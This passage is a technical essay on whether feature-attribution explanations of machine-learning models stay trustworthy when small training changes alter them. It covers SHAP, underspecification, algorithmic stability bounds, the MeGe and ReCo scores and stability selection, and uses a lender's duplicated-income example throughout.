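# Should an explanation that changes under small training perturbations be trusted as evidence about a model?

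## What an explanation claims and what a training perturbation changes

Machine-learning models learn rules from examples, and in all but the smallest models nobody can read the learned rule directly. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, or explainers, which take a trained model, and often one input, and describe the model's behaviour. For a credit model, the explanation is usually a short list of the applicant's characteristics, each with a number for how far it raised or lowered the score. Lenders and hospitals use such lists to justify decisions, and scientists use them to find out which variables matter. But when a developer retrains the model with a new random seed, or without a few of the training examples, the explanation may change even though accuracy stays about the same.

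Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a loan and gives her number of open credit lines as the main reason. A month later, the lender retrains its model on nearly the same records. She applies again with the same details and is refused again, but the main reason is now her short employment history. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) describes a more serious case, in which the credit lines that hurt the application under one model would have helped it under a trivially different one. An applicant who closed two accounts because of the first explanation might reasonably want to know which explanation to believe.

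The explanation for an applicant can also change when nobody has retrained the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, took a classifier trained on German credit records and ran the same explainer twice on the same applicant, whom the model refused with high confidence. The top three features in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second run they were savings, checking account status and credit history. So a change in the explanation does not by itself show what caused it.

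### Where a change enters

Writing training and explanation as separate steps shows where each kind of change enters. Training is f = A(D, s), where a training procedure A takes data D and a random seed s and returns a model f. The seed determines such things as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. An explanation is E(f, x, r), where x is the input, here the applicant's details, and r is the explainer's randomness. Explanations that describe the whole model rather than one decision omit x.

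| What someone changes | Term | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed for training | s | Explanation stability |
| A few training examples, or the subset used | D | Explanation stability |
| The explainer's random sample | r | Explainer noise |
| The input, slightly | x | Input robustness |
| The explanation method | E | Disagreement between methods |

A training perturbation is a small change to D or s. Explanation stability is how little the explanation of the same input or task changes under such a perturbation. Explainer noise is the variation in explanations when the trained model and the input are both fixed, as in the German credit case.

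Studying the effect of s alone requires holding r fixed. Brunet and colleagues reused the same random samples for every model they compared, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would have received identical explanations. This is not always possible in software. Hwang and colleagues found that one of the seeds in their explainer had no effect in the setting they used, so they could not control part of r.

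It is odd for a reason to depend on the seed, since nobody picks a seed because it judges borrowers better. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. It counts the seed as arbitrary because a developer learns its effect on the model only after training. But the seed can still shape the model, and an explanation that reflects its effects may be accurate.

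Accuracy in that sense is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes the particular model given to the explainer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies. Faithfulness concerns one model and its explanation, while stability compares explanations across several models, and by definition neither implies the other.

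Input robustness is distinct from both, although much of the literature also calls it "stability". In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) kept the model fixed and estimated the largest change in an explanation per unit of change in the input within a small neighbourhood. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in their survey of definitions, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that one paper may call a property robustness where another calls it stability or even fidelity.

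An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so evidence about its robustness to the input does not establish whether it is stable under retraining. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose top split is on the second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, at 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. A correct explainer should then give two different explanations, so its robustness to the input is poor. But if every retraining produces the same tree, its stability under retraining is perfect. A linear model can show the opposite pattern, with attributions that vary smoothly with the input but coefficients that differ between training runs.

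### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Most experiments on this subject use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction or to the model's overall performance. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the most common version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

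The calculation starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much the expected output moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages each feature's step over every possible order to get its attribution. The attributions plus the starting average add up exactly to the model's output for this applicant, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They showed that only one set of attributions satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions.

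The randomness comes from the computation, not the definition. An exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) subsets for each of d features, so software samples some of them. It also fills in the unrevealed features from a small "background" set of other people's records. Hwang and colleagues used 100 such records, the size common in SHAP's tutorials. A different draw of 100 can give a different ranking.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main ways to fill in an unrevealed feature. The interventional version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the features already revealed. The observational version draws only values that fit with the revealed features. For example, if the explainer has revealed a high income, it fills in savings typical of people with high incomes. For a linear model, the interventional version gives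 each feature an attribution equal to its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

### Two identical features

Suppose a lender's data contains two incomes for each past applicant, x1 from the application form and x2 from tax records, and the two are equal in every row. Suppose also that the lender wants to predict a quantity that is twice the income. The models 2·x1 and 2·x2 then make the same prediction for every past applicant. The random seed alone could determine which one a training run returns.

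Suppose an applicant's income is 3 and the average is 1. Both models output 6 for her and 2 on average, so the attributions for each model must sum to 4. In the model 2·x1, revealing x1 moves the output from 2 to 6 whether it is revealed first or second, and revealing x2 never changes the output. Interventional SHAP therefore assigns 4 to x1 and 0 to x2. For the model 2·x2, it assigns 0 to x1 and 4 to x2, which contradicts the first attribution even though each is exactly right about its own model.

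The two models belong to a family of models of the form a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2, all of which fit the data equally well. With a = −1, the model is 3·x2 − x1, and the attributions become −2 for the form and +6 for the tax record, so the income on the form now lowers the applicant's score. A reversal like the one Brunet and colleagues describe can therefore occur without any error in the explainer or loss of accuracy in the model.

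The two models can give different outputs for new applicants. If an applicant's income is 3 on the form and 1 on the tax record, the first model outputs 6 and the second outputs 2. The training data contained no such applicant, so it gave no basis for choosing between the models. The difference would matter a good deal to a lender worried about applicants who inflate their income on the form.

The example raises a problem for a common test of explainers. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rely on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, which they described but left for later discussion on its merits, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. An explainer that has described both of the lender's models correctly fails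 this test on the lender's records, where the two models agree, but not on the full set of inputs they could receive, because they disagree about the applicant with mismatched incomes. Whether the test is fair depends on which inputs count, and experimenters can usually check agreement only on the inputs they have.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from duplicated features. It argues that a reliable explainer should not arbitrarily favour one redundant feature over another, and criticises SHAP and similar methods because they may do so. Observational SHAP meets this requirement in our example. Revealing either income also determines the other, so whichever is revealed first receives the whole 4, and averaging over the two orders gives each income 2. The attributions are the same for every model in the family, including 2·x2, so the explanation is stable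 under retraining.

The observational version, however, no longer describes the particular model. The applicant would learn that her tax record accounted for half of her score when the model ignores her tax record entirely. Critics of this version, whose objections Chen and colleagues review, complain that it can credit features the model does not use. Critics of the interventional version reply that it evaluates the model on impossible cases, as the calculation above does by feeding the model applicants whose two incomes differ. If the purpose is only to describe the model 2·x1, the answer of 4 and 0 is right because the asymmetry is in the model, but an explanation may have another purpose.

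### Names for the models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which is almost literally the situation with the lender's two incomes. They show that pipelines identical except for the seed can produce models that rely on different shortcuts, and that these differences can appear when the models are used on new kinds of data.

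*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most a margin ε above that of a reference model, ideally the best in the class. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one event. The set includes all such models regardless of how they are found, whereas retraining with new seeds samples only the part that one training procedure reaches, which may be small. Measures of how much models vary over the whole set are a separate line of work.

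Models that perform almost equally well can also make conflicting predictions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity. In the paper's smallest example, 100 points sit in four groups of 25, and no linear classifier can get more than three groups right. Four classifiers reach that limit, each misclassifying a different group, so any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points. If the points were loan applicants, the choice of classifier would change who gets the loan, whereas in the example of the two incomes the choice of model changes only the reason for the decision, as long as each applicant's records match.

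The term "explanation multiplicity" refers to conflicting explanations of the same case, but researchers use it inconsistently. Brunet and colleagues mean conflicts that arise because the models differ. Hwang and colleagues mean any conflict between reruns of the whole pipeline, whether training or the explainer produced it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision on different evidence. A report of explanation multiplicity is hard to interpret unless it identifies the source of the conflict.

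### What a changed explanation could mean

When the lender's stated reason changes after retraining, there are broadly three possibilities. The two models may work in much the same way, with the difference coming from sampling noise or a flaw in the explanation method. Or the models may work differently, and the explanations may reflect that accurately. Brunet and colleagues allow for this when they remark that high-fidelity explanations ought to be sensitive to changes in the model. Or the model may have changed slightly, and the explainer may exaggerate the change. Subhash and colleagues note that some explanations change faster than the underlying model does as the input changes, and the same could happen as the model changes.

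The duplicated incomes show that the second reading is possible, but not how often it is correct. Attribution scores from a real network are, by themselves, poor evidence on that point. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares the top-ranked features of pairs of models that agree on a decision, and warns that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. In the worked example, we can check the coefficients to see which reading is correct, but a large network has no such coefficients, so distinguishing the readings requires an experiment designed to do so.

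Even a perfect experiment would leave open what the explanation was supposed to describe. It might describe the model that refused the applicant, the training procedure (what A tends to produce from data of this kind), or the world (what actually makes borrowers repay). Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, define these three targets precisely for two methods that explain a model as a whole. Applying a method to one fitted model explains that model. Averaging the explanations over many refits explains the training procedure. Applying the same method to the true relationship between features and outcome gives the quantity a scientist would like to know. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, extend this scheme to Shapley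 values.

The example of the two incomes shows how an explanation of the training procedure can differ from an explanation of a model. If half of all training runs return 2·x1 and half return 2·x2, the average attribution is 2 and 2, which is a fair summary of the procedure but false of every model it produces. Fisher and colleagues draw a related distinction. Their model reliance measures how much worse a given model predicts when a feature is scrambled, and the model 2·x1 relies on x1 completely. Their algorithm reliance compares the losses of two models, one trained with the feature and one without it. If x1 is removed, retraining returns 2·x2, which predicts just as well, so the algorithm does not rely on x1 or, by the same reasoning, on x2. Both measures are correct, but a reader who confused them would be badly misled.

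Chen and colleagues ran two experiments showing that which explainer looks better depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or the process behind the data. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by interventional and observational SHAP, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, which is what an applicant facing this particular model would want. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The sparse model they trained tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, while the observational ranking spread credit across the group. That ranking misdescribed the model but recovered more of the 40 genes, so it can be more useful for studying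 the biology.

Claims about the world need the most support. Molnar and colleagues imagine a researcher who fits a random forest to the records of 918 heart patients and asks whether the features important to the forest also matter for heart disease. They split the expected squared error of such an explanation into variance and squared bias. Random sampling within the explainer adds further error. Researchers can estimate the variance by refitting the model, but not the bias, because every refit shares it. Agreement across retraining runs is therefore evidence only of low variance.

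The lender could make the explanations agree across runs by penalising large squared coefficients in training. This penalty splits the weight between duplicate features, so every run would return a model very close to x1 + x2. Interventional SHAP would then give about 2 and 2 each time, and the explanation would be both stable and faithful. It would still not show whether the form or the tax record is the better guide to repayment, because the even split comes from the penalty and the data contain no applicant whose two incomes differ.

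## Stability in learning theory and its use for explanations

Since the 1970s, learning theorists have studied how much a learner's output changes when its training data change slightly. They call a learner algorithmically stable if its output changes little, and researchers who study explanations have adopted both the idea and the term. The original theory concerns prediction error. Models can make the same predictions from different features, as the lender's models 2·x1 and 2·x2 show, so a guarantee about explanations needs further conditions.

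### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, compared several definitions of stability, of which uniform stability is the strongest. Take a training procedure A, a training set D of m examples, and the set D\i that is left when someone removes example i. The procedure has uniform stability β if, for every D, every i and every possible point z,

|loss(A(D), z) − loss(A(D\i), z)| ≤ β.

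The training perturbation removes one example, and the model's loss on every possible point must change by at most β. Replacing an example instead changes the loss by at most 2β.

A small β guarantees a small gap between training error and test error. Error on the training examples is usually too optimistic because the learner has already seen them. But if the learner is uniformly stable, its loss on example i is almost what it would have been if i had never been in the training set, in which case i would be an ordinary new case. The average gap is therefore at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff also give a bound for a single training set. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

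test error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With 10,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/m, the bound allows a gap of about 0.06. With β = 1/√m it allows a gap of 4.9, so the bound is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore call a learner stable only if β shrinks like 1/m.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty on the model's size to the training objective, can achieve this. Removing one of m examples changes the average loss only by order 1/m, but if the objective is nearly flat around its minimum, even that change can move the minimum far. A penalty of λ times the model's squared size makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so the minimum can move only a little. For penalised linear models and their kernel extensions, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λm), where σ bounds how fast the loss changes with the prediction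 and κ bounds the size of the inputs. With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, β is at most 0.0001, the value that gave the gap of 0.06.

Bellet (2012) points out in *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* that penalties do not give uniform stability if they set many coefficients to exactly zero.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Many explainers for neural networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input feature changes. Suppose a model computes 2x, and after retraining it computes 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x). No prediction moves by more than 0.01. The gradient of the first model is 2 everywhere, but the gradient of the second is 2 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −8 and 12. A gradient explainer would correctly show that the feature raises the output in the first model but lowers it at many inputs in the second.

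A stricter limit on β does not keep the gradient stable. If the ripple is (1/m)·sin(10mx), predictions move by at most 1/m, as the theory requires, but the gradient still moves by up to 10, however large m is.

Weaker definitions of stability allow explanations to change even more. Hypothesis stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff also consider, averages the change in loss over points drawn from the same distribution as the data. If every applicant's two incomes match, a learner that switches from 2·x1 to 2·x2 when one record is removed has hypothesis stability with β = 0, but its interventional SHAP attributions change from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4. The switch would affect uniform stability only if the possible points include applicants whose two incomes differ.

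Some explanations are stable whenever the predictions are. Interventional SHAP computes each attribution from differences between two average outputs. If the outputs of two models differ by at most η on every input, including the artificial inputs that the explainer assembles, then each average changes by at most η and each attribution by at most 2η, provided the explainer reuses its random samples. The ripple of height 0.01 therefore changes a SHAP attribution by at most 0.02. That may still be enough to reverse the ranking of two features with nearly equal attributions.

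Penalised linear models are another favourable case, because their gradient is the list of coefficients. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that removing one example moves the learned function by at most κσ/(2λm), and for a linear model this movement is the distance between the old and new lists of coefficients. With the numbers above, it is at most 0.0001. A lender who penalises squared coefficients therefore gets a guarantee about explanations. The guarantee comes from a step in the proof, not from the theorem about test error, and that step requires a convex objective, which deep networks do not have.

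### MeGe and ReCo

For deep networks, one can measure the stability of explanations directly. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) does this for image classifiers, where a feature attribution is a heatmap with a number for each pixel.

They split the data into five folds and trained five models, each on all the folds but one. For each image x in fold i, they compared the heatmap from model i, which was not trained on x, with the heatmaps from the other four models, which were. They measured the distance between two heatmaps as 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between their pixel rankings. The set S⁼ contains the distances for pairs in which both models classified the image correctly, and S≠ contains those for pairs in which exactly one did. They discarded the cases where both were wrong.

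The first score, mean generalisability or MeGe, is high when models that agree on the right answer also give similar heatmaps:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S⁼).

The second, relative consistency or ReCo, rests on the idea that the same evidence should not support two contradictory answers. Distances in S≠ should therefore be larger than distances in S⁼, and ReCo measures how well a threshold γ separates them:

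ReCo = max over γ of (share of distances ≤ γ that belong to S⁼) + (share of distances > γ that belong to S≠) − 1.

This is a much larger perturbation than the removal of one example. Any two of the five models share three of their four training folds, so a quarter of each model's training data is missing from the other's. The distances may also include explainer noise, since two of the explainers tested draw random samples and Fel and colleagues report no comparison of two explanations of the same model.

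Because the distance uses the absolute value of ρ, a complete reversal of the ranking counts as perfect agreement. For example, the lender's attributions of 4 and 0 against 0 and 4 have ρ = −1, so their distance is zero. An exact reversal is unlikely among thousands of pixels but possible in a table with a few features. The distance also cannot exceed 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but several published scores do. The experiments presumably used a different scaling, so the scores are safer to read as a ranking than as amounts.

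ReCo has a different problem. Fel and colleagues wanted it to be independent of the models' accuracy, but the shares in the printed formula depend on how many distances each set contains. Suppose 80 of 100 distances belong to S⁼ and the largest belongs to S≠. A threshold just below the largest gives 80/99 + 1 − 1, or about 0.81, regardless of how the other 99 are ordered. The same formula appears in Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which includes this work.

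### What the scores measured

As a check, Fel and colleagues deliberately damaged their models by adding noise to the weights in 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the layers, or by training on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. For every explainer they tested, MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased.

Fel and colleagues compared this with a fidelity score, which is meant to measure faithfulness. To compute it, they blanked random sets of pixels, recorded how far the model's score for the class dropped, and correlated the drops with the total attribution of the blanked pixels. On ImageNet photographs, fidelity did not fall as the models got worse. They conclude that fidelity alone cannot establish that an explanation is trustworthy.

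But a faithfulness score should behave this way. An accurate description of a bad model is still accurate, and a model trained on wrong labels may well use rules that vary with the training data. The experiment mainly shows that MeGe and ReCo respond to the quality of the model, while fidelity responds to the match between model and explanation. Fel accepts much of this in his thesis, where he presents the scores as a way to find models with better explanations as well as to compare explainers.

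The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allow a closer comparison. Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over 60 noisy copies of the image. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does something similar, but uses gradients from a series of images between a blank image and the real one. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ enlarge a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and RISE hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The fidelity and MeGe columns are for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

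| Explainer | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

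Fel and colleagues assume that a reliable explanation should be stable when the training data change slightly, and the thesis goes further, making the trustworthiness of explanations depend on algorithmic stability. Their own table gives reason to doubt this. Integrated Gradients has a slightly higher MeGe than RISE, but its fidelity is only 0.11, against 0.84 for RISE. Fel and colleagues explain that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, and since both models receive the same image, the two heatmaps resemble each other whatever the models do. An explainer that ignored the model and returned the image itself would have a perfect MeGe of 1. ReCo partly protects against this, because such an explainer would also give identical heatmaps when the models disagree.

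The assumption also fails in the other direction, because the SHAP explanations of the lender's two models were unstable but exact. Stability across folds is more relevant to a claim about the training procedure, such as "classifiers trained on these photographs usually recognise a panda by the black fur around its eyes".

"Generalisability" can be a confusing word here because learning theorists have also studied how explanations generalise across inputs. In 2021, Jeffrey Li and colleagues proved generalisation bounds for local explanations, which approximate a model by a simpler one near a given input. They asked, among other things, whether an approximation that fits well at the sampled inputs will also fit at new ones. The model stays fixed in that problem while the inputs vary, so a good bound is evidence of how well the explanations describe this model but not of what would happen after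 retraining.

### Networks with limited slopes

The last column of the table comes from 1-Lipschitz networks, which Fel and colleagues built so that the output can never change by more than the input does. ReCo rose for six of the seven explainers, with the largest rise for SmoothGrad, from 0.15 to 0.90. It fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++, which was also the only explainer whose MeGe did not improve. All the networks had similar accuracy, at 78 ± 4 per cent.

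The constraint limits the size of every gradient, so it rules out the ripple whose gradient reaches 10. Networks can still disagree, since one could have a gradient of 1 where another has −1. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers, making it much shallower than ResNet-18. A network that small might have given more consistent heatmaps even without the constraint.

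Limiting the curvature would do more, because close predictions would then imply close gradients. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) is never higher than 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. By a classical inequality for functions on the whole line, the square of the largest slope is at most twice the largest height times the largest curvature. If the difference between two models had a height of at most 0.01 and a curvature of at most 1, their gradients could differ by at most about 0.14.

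### Bounds on retraining

In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), Meyer, Ley and colleagues derived bounds for neural networks in which curvature plays a similar role. They were concerned with people who act on an explanation and then find that the lender has updated its model. The training data shifts from D1 to D2, and the new model's gradient has to stay close to the old one's.

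The argument has two steps. The first limits how far the network's weights θ move when a developer continues training on the new data:

‖θ2 − θ1‖ ≤ √(L·d(D1, D2)/γ) + C.

To compute d, one pairs each old example with a new one so that the pairs are as close as possible, and measures the distance within the pairs. L is the greatest rate at which the first model's output changes with its input, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The constant C accounts for the new model's imperfect fit to its data. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term if L stays the same.

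The second step bounds the average change in the gradient by the distance the weights moved times a sensitivity factor. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, this factor is at most the typical size of the weights plus a term proportional to the greatest curvature of the activation function (the non-linear function each unit applies). Smooth activations and small weights therefore keep explanations closer together.

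The proof assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum and that each dataset leads to a single minimum. The bound therefore does not apply to the case of most interest here, in which many models fit the lender's records equally well because there is no weight decay. It also does not cover a change of random seed. Meyer and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and offer the bounds as a guide to which training choices help, not as estimates of how much an explanation will change.

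Their experiments used networks of five layers with 50 units each, on three tabular datasets: life expectancy by country, home-equity loans, and adult incomes. For the life-expectancy data, they tested a realistic shift by training on the records from before 2012 and then retraining from scratch on all years, starting from the same initial weights. The gradients moved by 0.295 on average with no weight decay, 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001, and 0.003 with 0.01. Accuracy was similar throughout. Part of the reduction in movement may be trivial, because weight decay also shrinks the gradients, and small gradients cannot be far apart. Replacing the usual activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner, with progressively smoother versions reduced the movement from 0.150 to 0.102 and then to 0.076.

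They also measured the share of test cases for which the two models have the same three top-ranked features with the same signs, ignoring the size of the attributions. The shift in the loan and income data was a small amount of random noise added to the training examples. LIME, one of the explainers, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the case being explained.

| Explainer | Life expectancy | Home-equity loans | Adult income |
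|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

For the loan applicants, SHAP gave the same three signed reasons after retraining in only about one case in five. The income data have six features, so fewer combinations of reasons are possible. LIME and SHAP both sample at random, so some of their instability may be noise from the explainers themselves, which the theory does not address.

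SmoothGrad was by far the most stable explainer in these experiments, although it had scored poorly on ResNet-18, so its stability depends on the model and the kind of data as well as on the method. The ripple example suggests why it can do so well. The average slope over a window is the difference in height between the two ends divided by the width, so averaging over a window 0.1 wide reduces the ripple's gradient from as much as 10 to at most 0.2. SmoothGrad can therefore be stable when the predictions are, but it achieves this by discarding local detail. The average may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know the effect of a moderate change in income, but an engineer looking for ripples would miss them.

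Meyer and colleagues advise developers to use the smoothest activation and the strongest weight decay that do not reduce accuracy, and to continue training an existing model where possible instead of starting again. In their experiments, longer training, higher learning rates and smaller batches all made gradients less stable. This is sensible advice for a lender that wants its explanations to remain useful to applicants. But continued training also preserves chance results from the first run. If that run happened to return 2·x1, later updates on similar data will probably stay near 2·x1, and the explanation will be stable only because training did not explore the other possible models.

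### Stability selection

Statisticians have also used instability as a filter. A scientist may want to know which of thousands of genes affect some outcome, but get a different answer from every subset of the data. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposed running the feature-selection method many times, each time on a random half of the data, and keeping only the features selected in a large share of the runs.

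The perturbation is the loss of half the data, and a feature's place in the selected set has to survive it. What follows is a limit on mistakes about the world. If there are p features and each run selects q of them on average, the expected number of irrelevant features that pass the filter is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)·p).

With 1,000 features, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, this is 400/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises it to 2.

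If the method is no worse than guessing and treats all irrelevant features alike, a given irrelevant feature has at most a 0.02 chance (20 in 1,000) of being selected in any run. When the data are split into two halves, the halves share no examples, so the chance that the feature is selected in both is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. A feature that passes the threshold is missing from at most a tenth of the first halves and a tenth of the second halves, so it must be selected in both halves in at least 80 per cent of splits. The probability of this for an irrelevant feature is at most 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. Over 1,000 features, this gives the bound of 0.5 on the expected number of irrelevant features that pass.

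Such a result needs assumptions to address the bias that Molnar and colleagues describe, since agreement across refits shows only that the variance is low. One assumption is that the method treats all irrelevant features alike, with no systematic preference for any of them, which statisticians call exchangeability. Real data can easily violate this. A postcode that closely tracks income might be selected in every run even if it has no effect on repayment once income is known, and it would then pass any threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

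Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoided the assumption by bounding a different quantity. Their variant runs the method on complementary halves of the data and limits the expected number of selected features that the original method would rarely select. This limit describes the procedure's behavior and holds whether or not those features are actually relevant.

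Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate their method on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real connection between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. They applied the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the usual way to optimise prediction, the model included 14 shuffled genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often the Lasso selected them across subsamples of half the data, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also randomised the penalties, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled gene.

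If the assumptions hold, the filter gives good evidence that the features it keeps matter, but much weaker evidence that the features it drops don't. Suppose the Lasso picks one of the lender's two identical income features at random. Each then appears in about half of the runs, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so the filter discards both even though income completely determines the outcome. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the method selects at least one member of a group of related features. The group "income" would then appear in every run.

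### Replicability

In 2022, Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement, now known as replicability. Two analysts run the same algorithm with the same random seed on separate samples from the same population, so the perturbation replaces the whole dataset. The algorithm is replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ for some small ρ, they get identical outputs, not just close ones.

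Because the outputs are identical, the guarantee carries over to explanations. If two analysts obtain the same model, any explainer gives them the same explanation of the same case, as long as they also share its random samples. Uniform stability does not guarantee this, because two models that are close but not identical can still have very different gradients.

An algorithm can achieve replicability by rounding its results to a grid whose position depends on the shared seed. Suppose two analysts estimate the importance of a feature as 0.412 and 0.418. If they round to the same randomly placed grid with steps of 0.1, the probability that a boundary falls between the two estimates is 0.006/0.1, or 6 per cent. Otherwise both report the same number. An explainer that returns averages over samples could use the same method, though its attributions would be coarser.

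However, the shared seed is essential. A replicable learner may use it to choose between 2·x1 and 2·x2, and then every analyst with that seed will name the same income as the reason for a decision. Analysts with another seed may all name the other income.

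## Theorems on when explanations cannot be stable

Weight decay and smoother activations can make explanations more stable, but for some learners and some kinds of explanation, stability cannot be guaranteed. Most of the proofs rely on features that carry the same information, as the lender's two incomes do.

### Sparse models and short explanations

A loan applicant can do little with a list of two hundred features. One way to get a shorter list is to train a sparse model, whose coefficients are mostly zero, and report only the features with nonzero coefficients. The Lasso produces such a model by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that the Lasso cannot be uniformly stable.

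When the two incomes match, the models 2·x1, x1 + x2 and 2·x2 fit equally well. The absolute coefficients sum to 2 in each model, so the Lasso penalty is the same for all three. The squared coefficients sum to 4, 2 and 4, so a squared penalty selects x1 + x2, which splits the weight evenly.

Suppose the lender adds one unusual applicant to its data, with an income of 0 on the form, 3 on the tax record, and an outcome of 0. The model 2·x1 predicts 0 for her and is still right about everyone else, so the Lasso returns it. (I ignore the slight shrinkage of the coefficients caused by the penalty.) If the lender removes her record, all the remaining incomes match again and the Lasso may return 2·x2, which predicts 6 for her. Even with a million records, removing this one could change the error on a possible applicant from 0 to 6 and base every decision on the tax record instead of the form.

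The general proof duplicates every feature and chooses the unusual record that changes the loss most. This change equals what Xu and colleagues call the trivial bound, which is the largest loss that a learner trained on any dataset could have on a point whose true value is zero. More data does not reduce this bound, but Bousquet and Elisseeff require β to shrink like 1/m.

Always breaking ties in favor of the form would let the Lasso keep 2·x1 after the removal, but it would not prevent the jump for every unusual applicant. If she instead has 3 on the form and 0 on the tax record, the Lasso returns 2·x2 with her record and 2·x1 without it, and the error again jumps by 6. Splitting ties evenly would return x1 + x2 after the removal, which halves the jump to 3 but gives up sparsity. With a squared penalty and many records, by contrast, including her record barely moves the model away from an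 even split.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extended the result to any learner that gives weight to at most one of two identical features. Such a learner cannot be uniformly stable.

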